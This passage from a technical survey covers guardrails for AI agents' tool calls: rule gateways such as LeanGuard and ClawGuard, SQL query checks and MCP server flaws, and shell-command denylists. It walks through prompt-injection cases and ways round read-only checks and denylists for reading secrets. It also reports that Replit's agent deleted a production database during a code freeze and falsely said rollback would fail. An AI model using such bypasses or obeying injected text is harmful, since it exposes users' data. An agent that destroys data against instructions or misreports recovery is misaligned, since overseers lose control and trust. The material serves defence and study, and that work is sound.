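A policy's text shows which rules an operator could write, but not which ones an agent will run into. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) recorded which rules an agent ran into. LeanGuard checks each tool call against rules written in Lean 4, a programming language also used to write mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

LeanGuard first takes a snapshot of the relevant records and derives the facts it needs from them. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so an injected note claiming that the customer has approved a payment has no effect. LeanGuard then applies three kinds of rule:

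- A permit makes an action available. Without one, the call fails.
- A requirement adds a condition, such as ownership of the order.
- A forbid blocks an action outright.

A call runs only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and LeanGuard evaluates all of them without an error. A broad permit therefore can't override a narrow requirement. Missing or damaged data counts as an error, which solves the problem of the two empty customer IDs.

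Rules can also require that something was true at the previous event, at some earlier time, or continuously since a given event, and can limit this to one customer or one order. LeanGuard records a call before running it, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is still unknown. A customer's confirmation is valid once, for one exact set of arguments. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules, but not that the rules match the company's policy.

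The LeanGuard evaluation used 278 τ²-bench tasks from retail, airlines and telecom, and five Qwen models ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model did the tasks twice, once with a bare refusal after a blocked call and once with an explanation. LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls in total.

| Cause | Stopped calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure | 572 | A change without the customer's confirmation, or to another customer's record |
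| Invalid invocation | 551 | A tool the agent may not call |
| Wrong time | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer or reading the record |
| Prohibited by policy | 313 | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket |
| Wrong state | 157 | Returning an order that hasn't arrived |
| Software fault | 72 | An error in the connection to the benchmark |

The numbers add up to more than 1,702 because a call can fail for several reasons. Of the 551 invalid invocations, 534 were calls to tools the agent had no permit to use, nearly all of them functions on the telecom customer's own phone. The other 17 had arguments that failed the schema. A schema check alone would have stopped 1 percent of the 1,702 calls, and a list of permitted tools another 31 percent. Stopping most of the rest would have required knowledge of the customer, the record or earlier events.

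The number of stopped calls is a poor measure of harm prevented, however. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 runs without LeanGuard, they found at least 33 calls that broke its rules and changed data. The benchmark's own tools reject many bad calls, and each repeat of a blocked call adds to the count. Of the 411 calls at the wrong time, 164 broke no rules except two that are stricter than the benchmark's policy.

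The many ordering failures seem to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that τ²-bench's airline policy needs no ordering rules. The results probably differ because Hong and colleagues added the user's ID as an argument to some tools, so an agent that hadn't yet identified the customer couldn't make a valid call. This turns an ordering rule into a check on a single call, but it relies on the model to supply the correct ID.

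The two studies also differ on how much legitimate work suffers. Without LeanGuard, the Qwen models completed 72.7 percent of the tasks. Completion fell significantly, to 68.9 percent, with bare refusals, but the drop to 70.9 percent with explanations after each blocked call was not significant. Explanations also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. This somewhat supports the idea that error messages help, although the difference in completion between explanations and bare refusals could be due to chance.

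The drop in completion came from the retail tasks, where the rate fell from 73.9 to 66.0 percent even with explanations. In the airline tasks, the only part of τ²-bench that Hong and colleagues used, it rose from 68.8 to 71.2 percent. An operator therefore can't infer from airline results alone that rules won't reduce completion in another domain.

Sankar and colleagues also compared LeanGuard with ToolSafe, a model that judges each call, and Progent, which limits an agent's privileges by rule. Calls that broke the rules took effect in 2.0 percent of runs with no protection, 1.6 percent with ToolSafe, 2.6 percent with Progent and none with LeanGuard. But LeanGuard's zero was again guaranteed, because its own rules defined what counted as a violation.

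### Tools with unknown effects

A gateway can apply an ownership rule only if it can determine what a call will do. Sankar and colleagues tested this on DTap, a collection of simulated applications with attacks. They wrote contracts for 199 tools, each listing the tool's arguments and its effects, such as reading a record or placing a trade. LeanGuard blocks a call if the tool has no contract or if it can't determine the call's effect from the contract.

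This happened 5,792 times. Almost half of these calls (2,728) were general shell commands. Another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares at the market price, which LeanGuard can't check against a budget without knowing the price.

The attack success rate fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent when the attacker wrote to the agent directly, and from 22.3 to 3.8 percent when the attack came through a tool's output. But the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

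Unknown effects caused only a small part of that loss. Most of it occurred because the session had permission to read but not to write, so bookings, trades and emails all failed. Of the 1,918 legitimate tasks that succeeded without LeanGuard and failed with it, 992 were first blocked by a refused patient registration and 810 by another write without permission. Only 67 were first blocked by an unknown effect, 60 of them in finance. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely need to write, completion stayed at about 75 percent while the direct attack rate fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. Attack rates elsewhere were low partly because the agent could do very little.

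A gateway that checks only tool calls can miss attacks that need no forbidden call, because it doesn't examine the agent's replies. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the agent made no call that changed anything. The harm was in its reply, for example a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

### Who writes the rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, have people write rules by hand in a small language. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response, which may be to stop the action, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or run some other action. The ownership rule for refunds would look roughly like this:

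```
rule @refund_own_order
trigger issue_refund
check !order_belongs_to_verified_customer
enforce stop
end
```

This is easy to read, but the actual check is in `order_belongs_to_verified_customer`, which a programmer still has to write and connect to the shop's data.

In tests, hand-written rules stopped over 90 percent of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, with delays measured in milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, 96 percent of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71 percent of the hazards. The model's rules for code caught 87 percent of the risky code. The hand-written rules did better, although it presumably helps to know in advance which kinds of danger a test contains.

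Experts can write mistaken rules, and a gateway will repeat the mistake every time it applies one. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception still gives a wrong decision, however predictable the system is. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rules for tool calls, reports two such failures. In one, an injected calendar event got through with both models tested because the rule was weaker than the clause it was supposed to enforce. In the other, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address from the user's own request, and no clause in the written policy forbade it.

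A language model can save time by translating a written policy into rules, but its errors are hard to spot. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translated 372 policy statements into the rule language Rego. With a single prompt, 15.3 percent of the translations passed all checks. The pass rate rose to 50.3 percent with a procedure that splits each statement into parts, compares them with a list of valid terms and tests the output.

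The single prompt left out the ownership condition in 60 percent of the policies that needed one and got 62.5 percent of the prohibitions wrong. For the refund tool, a missing ownership condition would let any verified customer claim a refund on any order. The exact rates are uncertain because the percentages may come from small groups (62.5 percent could be five policies out of eight). The type of error matters more, because a rule with such an error can compile without any warning. LeanGuard's developers also used a model to draft rules, but people reviewed and corrected all 45 before the tests.

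In *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes new rules for every task. Before the agent calls any tool, the model reads the user's request and proposes which websites, files and commands the task needs. The user reviews the list and can change it. ClawGuard also applies fixed rules from the operator, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, and the task's rules can't override them. Any call that the rules neither permit nor forbid waits for the user's approval.

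If a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the result, the rules might permit the blog's address, a reports folder and the tools for fetching, reading and writing. If one post contains an instruction to send out the user's private key, the rules block the resulting shell command both because the task doesn't need the shell and because the baseline protects the key. The injected instruction couldn't influence the rules because the model proposed them before it read the post.

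Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models. The table gives the average share of attacks prevented.

| Attack benchmark | How the attack arrives | Without ClawGuard | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Files that teach an agent new skills | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned MCP tools | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | Various parts of MCP | 75.9% | 94.2% |

ClawGuard helped some models more than others. On SkillInject, it raised the share of attacks that DeepSeek-V3.2 prevented from 25 to 77 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 already prevented 98 percent without it. When the attacks came from instructions in web pages and documents, every model prevented at least 92.8 percent without ClawGuard and at least 99 percent with it.

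During these tests, ClawGuard automatically refused every call that needed approval, as if the user never approved anything. Under that policy, the agents kept 87.4 percent of their normal performance on legitimate tasks. With up to three approvals per task, they kept 95.1 percent, but nobody measured how many attacks a real user would approve. The results can't be attributed to the rules alone, because ClawGuard also uses a language model to inspect skill files.

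The quality of model-written rules depends partly on the model. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes treated a malicious skill's behavior as part of the task, and that their rules also blocked more legitimate work. *AIR* (2026) reports that some rules written by GPT-5 were too closely tied to the examples or too abstract, and concludes that people need to check them. ClawGuard has the user check the rules, but the user may know what the task is for without knowing which files and commands it requires.

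A more basic problem with the refund tool is that the user is the customer asking for money. If Ana requests refunds on five orders, the model will propose rules that permit all five, and she'll gladly confirm them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ClawGuard overrides a malicious user only where the baseline forbids the action. The shop would have to write the ownership and ordering rules itself and put them in the baseline, where neither Ana nor the model can change them.

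## Database queries

Unlike the refund tool, many database tools take a single string of SQL, the language programs use to query and change most business databases. A schema check is of little use for such a string, so the gateway has to evaluate the query itself.

### Injected values and harmful queries

Classic SQL injection affects programs that build queries by pasting text together. Suppose a website lets customers look up an invoice by number and pastes whatever they type into a query. If someone types a fragment of SQL instead of a number, the database runs it as part of the command, because nothing in the query separates the customer's text from the program's. Parameterized queries are an old and reliable fix. The program puts a placeholder where the value belongs and sends the value separately, so the database never treats the value as SQL.

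When an agent writes the whole query, the query can do harm without SQL injection. `DELETE FROM invoices` is valid SQL, and the database will run it and empty the table. Placeholders don't prevent this because they only stop values from being run as SQL, and here the harm is in the command itself.

Text patterns designed to catch classic SQL injection work poorly for agents. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway with seven SQL patterns, which look for OR conditions, UNION (which appends the results of a second read), time delays, hexadecimal text, joined strings and several statements in a row. An attacker on a search page needs such tricks because the program has already fixed the start of the query. For instance, the attacker can't remove a filter, so they defeat it by adding an alternative that is always true. An agent that writes the whole query can leave the filter out.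 Ordinary business questions also often use OR, and all six legitimate calls that AEGIS wrongly stopped in its tests had OR filters.

### From a chat message to a query

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how a chat message can become a harmful query. The researchers built a job-listing site with a chatbot that used the LangChain toolkit and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to translate questions into SQL. The chatbot's database account had full rights, and a request in plain English was enough to change another user's phone number.

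The researchers then added bans to the model's prompt. One prohibited any change to the data, and another prohibited showing a user anyone else's records. Attackers got past each ban in all 30 attempts. An attack could also come from text stored in the database. In one test, text hidden in a job listing made the agent change a user's email address to the attacker's and then answer the original question about jobs without mentioning the change.

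The models are old, and GPT-4 already resisted this last attack in 2023, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest. The tests of defenses remain more relevant because most of those defenses don't depend on the model.

| Attack | Defenses that stopped it |
|---|---|
| Delete a table | Database permissions |
| Change a record | Database permissions |
| Read out a whole table | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
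| Get past a ban on changes | Database permissions |
| Get past a ban on reading other users' data | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
| Plant a false answer in a record | Second model |
| Plant instructions for a change in a record | Database permissions; second model |

Query rewriting replaces each sensitive table in a query with a version that contains only the current user's rows, which took about 2 milliseconds. Preloading puts the user's own data in the prompt so the agent doesn't have to query for it. A second model checks query results for injected instructions, which added about 0.4 seconds per check. An attacker may be able to deceive that model too. No single defense stopped more than four of the seven attacks.

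In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) extend the idea to other old weaknesses of web applications. They conclude that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the flaw itself. The job site fits this description, since its real weakness was an account with full rights. In their experiment, which involved web requests rather than SQL, seven models differed widely in how easily an attacker could steer them. A model that is harder to steer may therefore make successful attacks rarer, but it doesn't change the account's rights.

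### Fixed tools in place of free SQL

The strongest restriction is to let the model write no SQL. For a tool like `find_invoices`, a developer writes the query with a placeholder for the number of days overdue, and the model supplies only the number. The agent can't use the tool to delete a table or read a column that the query doesn't mention. It can still supply a wrong value, such as another customer's ID in a tool that accepts one, and the ownership rules cover that risk.

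Restricting an agent to prewritten query tools makes it less flexible. If a manager asks which customers pay late only in December, and nobody wrote a tool for that, the agent can't answer. For this reason, many companies let agents write their own SQL.

A fixed tool must also use its placeholders properly. In June 2025, Trend Micro reported that Anthropic's reference MCP server for SQLite, a small database that many applications embed, pasted input directly into its queries. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* illustrates the danger with a support desk. A customer submits a ticket whose text breaks out of the query and creates a second ticket containing instructions to the model. The second ticket is already marked "open", so it skips the screening that pending tickets go through. An agent later reads it and emails the customer file to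 the attacker.

Query placeholders would have prevented the second ticket. The database would still have stored the instructions in the first ticket as text, but that ticket would at least have gone through screening. Anthropic had already archived the server as a demonstration and planned no patch, although developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times.

Trend Micro's suggested fix is weaker than its advice. The fix accepts the query text and the values as separate arguments, but the model still writes the query text and can put values directly in it. The fix also rejects any query that contains a semicolon, even inside harmless quoted text.

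### Parsing a query

If the agent does write SQL, the gateway should parse it, which means converting the text into a syntax tree that records the role of each part. Take this query for invoices that are either very late or very large:

```sql
SELECT customer, amount
FROM invoices
WHERE days_overdue > 60 OR amount > 10000
```

A simplified version of its tree would contain the following:

```
statement   SELECT
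tables      invoices
columns     customer, amount, days_overdue
condition   days_overdue > 60 OR amount > 10000
functions   none
```

After parsing a query into a tree, the gateway can apply rules to tables and operations instead of words. For example, a search for the phrase "delete my account" in customer messages contains the word "delete", but the tree represents that word as part of a quoted value, not as a command. The parser must use the same SQL dialect as the database, or the two may interpret a query differently.

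The first rule should limit each call to one statement. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, let an agent run any query but wrapped each one in a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL blocks changes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the software connecting the server to the database accepted several statements in one string. The first could therefore end the transaction, and the next could delete every table.

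A researcher reported this flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the server the same day, but never published the fix as a package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week. The fix Datadog supplied uses prepared statements, which the database accepts only one at a time.

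Enginsight's *CVE-2026-12045* describes the same flaw in the AI assistant of pgAdmin 4, an administration program for PostgreSQL. An attacker could exploit it by planting text in the database. According to OSV's *ProxySQL MCP run_sql_readonly executes side-effecting MySQL multi-statements despite read-only contract*, the database proxy ProxySQL checked only a query's first word and whether the query contained forbidden strings, so a read followed by a command to rename a table passed. Allowing only one statement per call would have stopped both attacks.

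### Statements, tables and functions

A single statement can still delete every invoice, so the gateway also needs a list of permitted statement types. It should check the whole parse tree against this list, because PostgreSQL allows a deletion inside a larger query that returns rows as a read would. Lists of permitted tables and columns further limit what a query can access. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed to read names and balances but not bank details.

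Listing the statements an agent may run is safer than listing those it may not. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed two flaws in its MCP server for PostgreSQL. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes the first to an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, which meant an attacker could change data in read-only mode. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that the read-only check also missed an export statement that can start programs on the database's machine. An allowlist containing only ordinary reads would have excluded that statement even if no one had anticipated it.

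Database functions need their own allowlist, because a read query can call a function that does more than read data. A server from ExecuteAutomation checked only that each query began with `SELECT`. Kodem Security's *CVE-2025-59333* demonstrates a query that passes this check and calls a built-in PostgreSQL function to end another user's session, which aborts whatever that user was running. OSV's advisory on the flaw, also titled *CVE-2025-59333*, recommends single statements, limits on tables and fine-grained database permissions.

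A rule that parses queries can still miss unsafe ones. Postgres MCP Pro, another server, checked function names in the syntax tree but skipped functions in the FROM clause. OSV's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* (2026) reports that this let an attacker read files on the database's machine. A rule of this kind should block any part of the tree that it doesn't recognize.

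These failures are common. According to *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026), the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand reported ways around read-only mode in 14 MCP servers for SQL databases in July 2026. The causes were incomplete denylists, poor validation (such as letting several statements through) and values inserted directly into queries. Vivek's company sells a hosted alternative to such servers, but the pattern matches the official records of the other flaws.

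### Limits on rows and cost

A permitted read can still return too much data or run too long. An example configuration for a MariaDB server, published by the software security company Socket, caps results at 1,000 rows and queries at 30 seconds. The gateway can add the row limit to any query that lacks one.

A row limit doesn't reduce the work much if the database has to sort a billion rows to find the first ten, so the time limit is also necessary. An agent can also read more data than the row limit suggests, either by fetching the next 1,000 rows in another call or by combining a whole column into one long value that counts as a single row. To prevent bulk reading, a gateway has to count rows and bytes across calls.

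### A restricted database role

All these checks happen before the query reaches the database. The database role, which is the account the gateway connects under, limits what any query can do once it arrives. If the role can read two tables but has no permission to write, a change fails even if the parser missed it. AWS calls this the strongest control. The flaw in AWS's handling of the export statement could be used to start a program only if the role was a superuser, which is exempt from nearly all permission checks, or had an explicit right to run programs.

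The role can't write because it lacks the permission, not because it is labelled "read-only". AWS and Vivek also recommend setting the role's transactions to read-only. This is worthwhile, but in PostgreSQL a session can change that default, while it can't give itself permission to write.

A restricted role would have prevented the table deletion on the reference PostgreSQL server, but not all of the damage. Such servers keep a few connections open and reuse them for different callers. Datadog Security Labs found that an attacker without write permission could still set the query time limit on a shared connection to one millisecond. Other callers' queries then failed until the server replaced the connection. The fix also discards each connection after one call.

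Forkast goes further, arguing that operators treat parsers and allowlists as security boundaries for the database when they are not. This is right for queries that read the server's files, because a database role can prohibit those reads outright. But some agents have to change data, and a role that can delete one invoice can usually delete them all, so the gateway's own rules matter more for those agents.

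### Row-level security

Ordinary permissions apply to tables and columns, so a role that can read one customer's row can read every customer's. Row-level security adds a condition to the table, and the database applies it to every query, much as Pedro and colleagues' query rewriting did outside the database. If the condition ties each row to a salesperson, a salesperson's query for all customers returns only their own customers.

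The database must receive the identity of the user behind each query. Vivek recommends that the server take this identity from the login, never from the model, and set it for one transaction only. If the setting lasted longer, a shared connection could apply it to the next user's request. If the agent can write its own SQL, the gateway must also block statements and functions that change the setting, or the agent could assign itself another identity.

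Row-level security doesn't help if the agent's role is exempt from it. In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated this with the MCP server of Supabase, a database hosting service. A developer asked a coding assistant to list recent support tickets, one of which contained instructions from an attacker. The assistant was connected through a role that bypasses all row-level security, and it copied a private table into the ticket, where the attacker could read it (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*).

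Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that row-level security remains fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server had operated at a higher privilege. Both accounts are correct, because the database's own rules exempt that higher privilege from row-level security. A role with access only to the tickets would have prevented the leak. Read-only mode would also have prevented this particular leak, because the assistant had to write to the ticket, but Supabase warns that an agent in read-only mode can still reveal data in other ways.

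Supabase says that no customer has reported such a leak. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, which reduced the risk but didn't remove it. It now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data (a business's live data). That is good advice for a coding assistant, but the invoice agent can't follow it because it needs the company's real invoices to do its job.

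### Backups and reversible writes

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr. He was building an application with the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. Lemkin confirmed in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

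Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. That separation would have prevented the deletion, provided the development agent had no password for production. The code freeze was only an instruction to the model. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that in new applications, developers must now move changes into production by hand.

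Backups limited the damage. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that Replit could restore the whole project with one click. However, backups wouldn't have recovered anything written after the last one, and they can't undo a leak. An operator should also practice restoring data from backups, since Lemkin would have lost everything if he had believed the agent.

A gateway can make some writes reversible. It can run the change in a transaction, count the affected rows and roll the transaction back if there are too many. An agent that removes duplicate invoices might reasonably delete three rows, but not 12,000. Alternatively, the tool can mark invoices as deleted and leave their removal to a later job, which gives somebody time to notice a mistake.

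### Five queries

Suppose the invoice agent may read invoices and customer records and delete duplicate invoices. The company tries three checks separately:

- A text pattern blocks OR conditions and any second statement after a semicolon.
- A parser rule admits one `SELECT` or `DELETE` per call on the two tables. Every `DELETE` must have a condition, and only a few functions, such as sums and dates, may appear.
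- A PostgreSQL role may read both tables and delete rows from the invoice table. It owns neither table.

| Query | Desired result | Text pattern | Parser rule | Database permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find invoices that are over 60 days late OR over $10,000 | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Read one invoice, then delete the invoice table | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Delete from the invoice table with no condition | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
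| Read the entire customer table | Depends on the task | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read that calls a function to end a colleague's session | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |

The text pattern gives the right answer only for the read followed by a table deletion, the one query that resembles classic injection. The permissions also block that query, because only a table's owner or a superuser may delete it. But they let one employee end another's session, because PostgreSQL lets a role end other sessions of the same role and the gateway connects all employees through one role. Giving each employee a separate role would prevent this.

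The parser rule does best, though it's easy to write good rules for five known queries. If it had a gap like the one in Postgres MCP Pro, the role would still protect the table itself, but not the invoices in it. The parser rule against deleting without a condition would also allow a deletion whose condition matches every invoice. Counting the affected rows covers that case.

All three checks allow the agent to read the customer table, which is sometimes correct. A nightly job that prepares account statements needs every customer's records, but answering a clerk's question about one late payment doesn't require them all. The company can give the job and the clerk different roles, and use row-level security if each clerk handles particular customers. But if every clerk may look up any customer, the database permissions have to allow access to every row, so the gateway has to limit how many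 rows the agent reads and where it sends them.

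## Shell commands

A coding agent usually has a shell tool, which takes one string and runs it as a command. Suppose a company lets such an agent work in a project folder that contains a `.env` file, where the developers keep a database password and keys for outside services. The agent has to search the code and run the tests, but it should never read that file.

Parsing helps less here than with SQL, because a shell command's syntax tree shows which programs the command starts and with which arguments, but not what those programs do. Many programs can print a file, including some that people normally use for something else. The command string can also be a small program that joins several commands, repeats them in a loop or starts another interpreter. An agent that can write files can also save a script that opens `.env` and then run that script under a harmless name.

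LeanGuard blocks shell commands whose effects it can't determine, but a coding agent could do very little under that rule. Most makers of coding agents instead let their agents use the shell and classify the commands.

### Three lists

Rule sets usually sort shell commands into three groups. A denylist blocks commands, an allowlist lets commands run without review, and a person or a second model reviews everything else. A company might block commands that print `.env`, allow `npm test`, and require review before installing new packages. Because people approve most of the requests they receive, the denylist has to stop nearly everything that must never run.

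The order in which an agent consults the lists matters. Anthropic documents six steps for its coding agent, Claude Code:

1. Hooks, which are the operator's own scripts, can block the call. A hook's approval doesn't skip the next two steps.
2. A matching deny rule blocks the call.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call for confirmation.
4. The permission mode may decide. One mode approves almost everything that gets this far, while another approves file edits inside the working folder.
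5. A matching allow rule approves the call. Claude Code also approves some calls here without any rule, including shell commands that it recognizes as read-only.
6. Anything left goes to an approval function that the application supplies, which can ask a person.

A narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. For example, a rule that denies `cat *.env*`, where the asterisks stand for any text, also blocks `cat sample.env`, which reads a template with no secrets in it. But according to Anthropic, a mod (a plug-in that runs its own code inside Claude Code) can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no centrally managed settings or company login.

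Step 5 lets `cat .env` run in the project folder without a permission prompt unless a deny rule blocks it, because `cat` is on the built-in list of read-only commands. A line in the project's instructions telling the agent to leave the file alone does not change this. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) classes such instructions as advice, and permission rules and sandboxes as enforced controls.

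Other agents use a different order. The agent from Docker, a maker of container software, checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. If an operator allows all `git` commands but requires confirmation for `git push`, Claude Code will ask before a push, whereas Docker's agent will run it because the allow rule matches first. An operator who copies a rule set from one product to another therefore has to test it again.

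In Claude Code's manual mode, a person handles the middle list, but recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes.

### Matching a command's text

The agent's software compares a rule such as `cat *.env*` with a command's text, so it first has to work out which text to compare. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts. The whole command can run without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but a deny rule applies if any part matches, even one nested inside a loop. Claude Code also strips certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, that run another command. If it can't parse a command, it doesn't treat the command as read-only, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

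Shell commands need careful checking because a checker that reads command text differently from the shell can approve one command while the shell runs another. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) attributes the 77 advisories on OpenClaw's command rules largely to this mismatch.

Correct parsing still doesn't make a command rule reliable. Anthropic's documentation states that such a rule covers the form of a command the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the same program can be started in other ways. It also calls argument patterns fragile. For example, a rule meant to limit a download program to one website must handle options in a different order, addresses stored in variables, and approved pages that redirect elsewhere.

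A rule that names the file, such as `Read(.env)` in Claude Code's deny list, works better. It covers the built-in file tools, shell commands that Claude Code recognizes as file commands (such as `cat` and `head`), and shell redirections that open the file. It doesn't cover a search of the whole folder that never names the file, or a script that opens the file.

### What counts as blocking an operation

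Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, a study from Ohio State University, measured how often real denylists leave such gaps. One of their examples comes from a public project that uses Claude Code:

```
cat *.env*
head *.env*
tail *.env*
less *.env*
more *.env*
grep *.env*
```

All six rules block familiar ways to print a secrets file, but Chen and Lin found standard programs that print it and aren't listed in the rules. At least one is on Claude Code's built-in list of read-only commands, so under these six rules it wouldn't reach the middle list.

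To count gaps like these, the study needs a definition of what a list is supposed to block. It defines an operation by its effect, as a function that turns one state of the file system into another. Two programs that work quite differently perform the same operation if they leave the same result. For reading, that result is the file's contents on the command's output. The study then defines three terms for a given list on a given computer:

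- An operation is **blocked** if the list stops at least one available command that performs it.
- It is **fully blocked** if the list stops every available command that performs it, with any arguments.
- It is **incompletely blocked** if the list stops at least one such command but another can still perform it.

The six rules only partly block reading `.env`. They don't block reading the project's README at all, so the study doesn't count reading it as a gap.

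Chen and Lin examined seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or owner. They left out network access, which would have required simulated servers. They also didn't treat running code as a separate operation, because it has no single characteristic effect on the file system. Instead, they counted a list that blocks an interpreter as blocking every file operation the interpreter could perform.

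The definition uses the commands on the list as evidence of the author's aim, which is reasonable for the six `.env` rules but less so for others. An author who blocks a download program to keep the agent off the network would probably also count as trying to stop file creation, since download programs can create files. Some of the gaps may therefore involve operations the author never meant to block.

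### How the study tested commands

Chen and Lin built a program, ShellSieve, that works out which operations a command can perform. They ran it on every command in the search path of a standard Debian Linux system and on the commands named in the denylists.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a command's help text, manual and any entry in a public catalogue of system programs that attackers misuse. It then proposed operations the command might perform and the arguments to use. It could not combine the command with others.

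ShellSieve ran each proposed command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could compare the files before and after. To test reading, it put a random marker in a file and checked whether the marker appeared in the command's output. To test deletion, it checked that the file was gone. To test permission changes, it chose permissions that differed from the file's existing ones, so a command that did nothing would fail. The checks ignored warnings and error codes because a command can trigger a warning or error and still print the secret.

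If a proposal failed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times. Finally, ShellSieve compared the operations each list blocked with those each remaining command could perform. The whole run took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker could afford to do the same for a single target.

The study contains few false alarms about what commands can do because every reported command worked in the sandbox. It may miss some commands, since the model can only test those it generates, so the counts are a lower limit in this respect.

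### How many lists have gaps

The collection contains 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules, all from public projects on GitHub (the paper gives 1,731 lists in one place). Chen and Lin found 24,453 repositories with Claude Code denylists and randomly sampled 1,000. Fewer lists came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because its command rules were new and still experimental. OpenCode is an open-source agent that works with models from several companies.

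| GitHub stars | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 936 | 130 | 563 | 1,629 |
| 100–999 | 57 | 4 | 8 | 69 |
| 1,000 or more | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 573 | 1,709 |

Of the lists among the 1,709 that blocked a given operation, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent did so incompletely, depending on the operation.

The problem affects popular projects as well as obscure ones, and all three agents. Chen and Lin found gaps in more than 44.4 percent of the lists for every operation in every group of projects, and in more than 46.2 percent for every operation with each agent. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 of them, so this is weak evidence that popular projects write better rules.

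Agent makers leave gaps too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of interpreters, script runners and shells that must go to the reviewing model, even if the user has an allow rule for them. Chen and Lin worked out the list's contents by experiment and found that it omitted a utility that is present on every Unix-like system and can also start a shell. This gap is narrower than one in an ordinary denylist, because the utility skips review only if one of the user's allow rules covers it. Anthropic was still reviewing their report when the paper appeared.

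None of these figures is measured coverage. The study assumes an attacker who can choose the agent's commands and who knows the list, which is often public along with the project's code. That attacker needs only one gap to get past the rules. An agent that is just reading its configuration will usually run `cat .env`, which the six rules will block. The rules will work less well if the agent treats the refusal as an error and tries another program.

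### Why the gaps exist

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why lists omit commands. The best supported is that the people who write the lists don't know those commands. Using Debian's popularity statistics, Chen and Lin found that less popular commands were more likely to get around a list. The paper reports this trend for all seven operations in one sentence and for all except deletion in another.

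They also conclude that list authors deliberately leave out versatile commands because agents need them for harmless work. Commands that perform several operations got around a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. But this difference doesn't show that the omissions were deliberate. A command that can both read and delete counts against lists that block reading and lists that block deletion, so it would get around more lists even if nobody had left it out on purpose.

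The paper rejects the explanation that a command's ability is hidden behind its apparent purpose. Among commands whose short community-written guide mentions an operation, 40.1 percent were gaps, compared with 5.7 percent of the rest. Many gaps therefore involve operations that the guides mention, but hidden abilities could still matter. The second group may be much larger, so 5.7 percent of it could be many commands.

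### The cost of completing a list

An author could try to add every missing command. The table gives the number that each incomplete list would need.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
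| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

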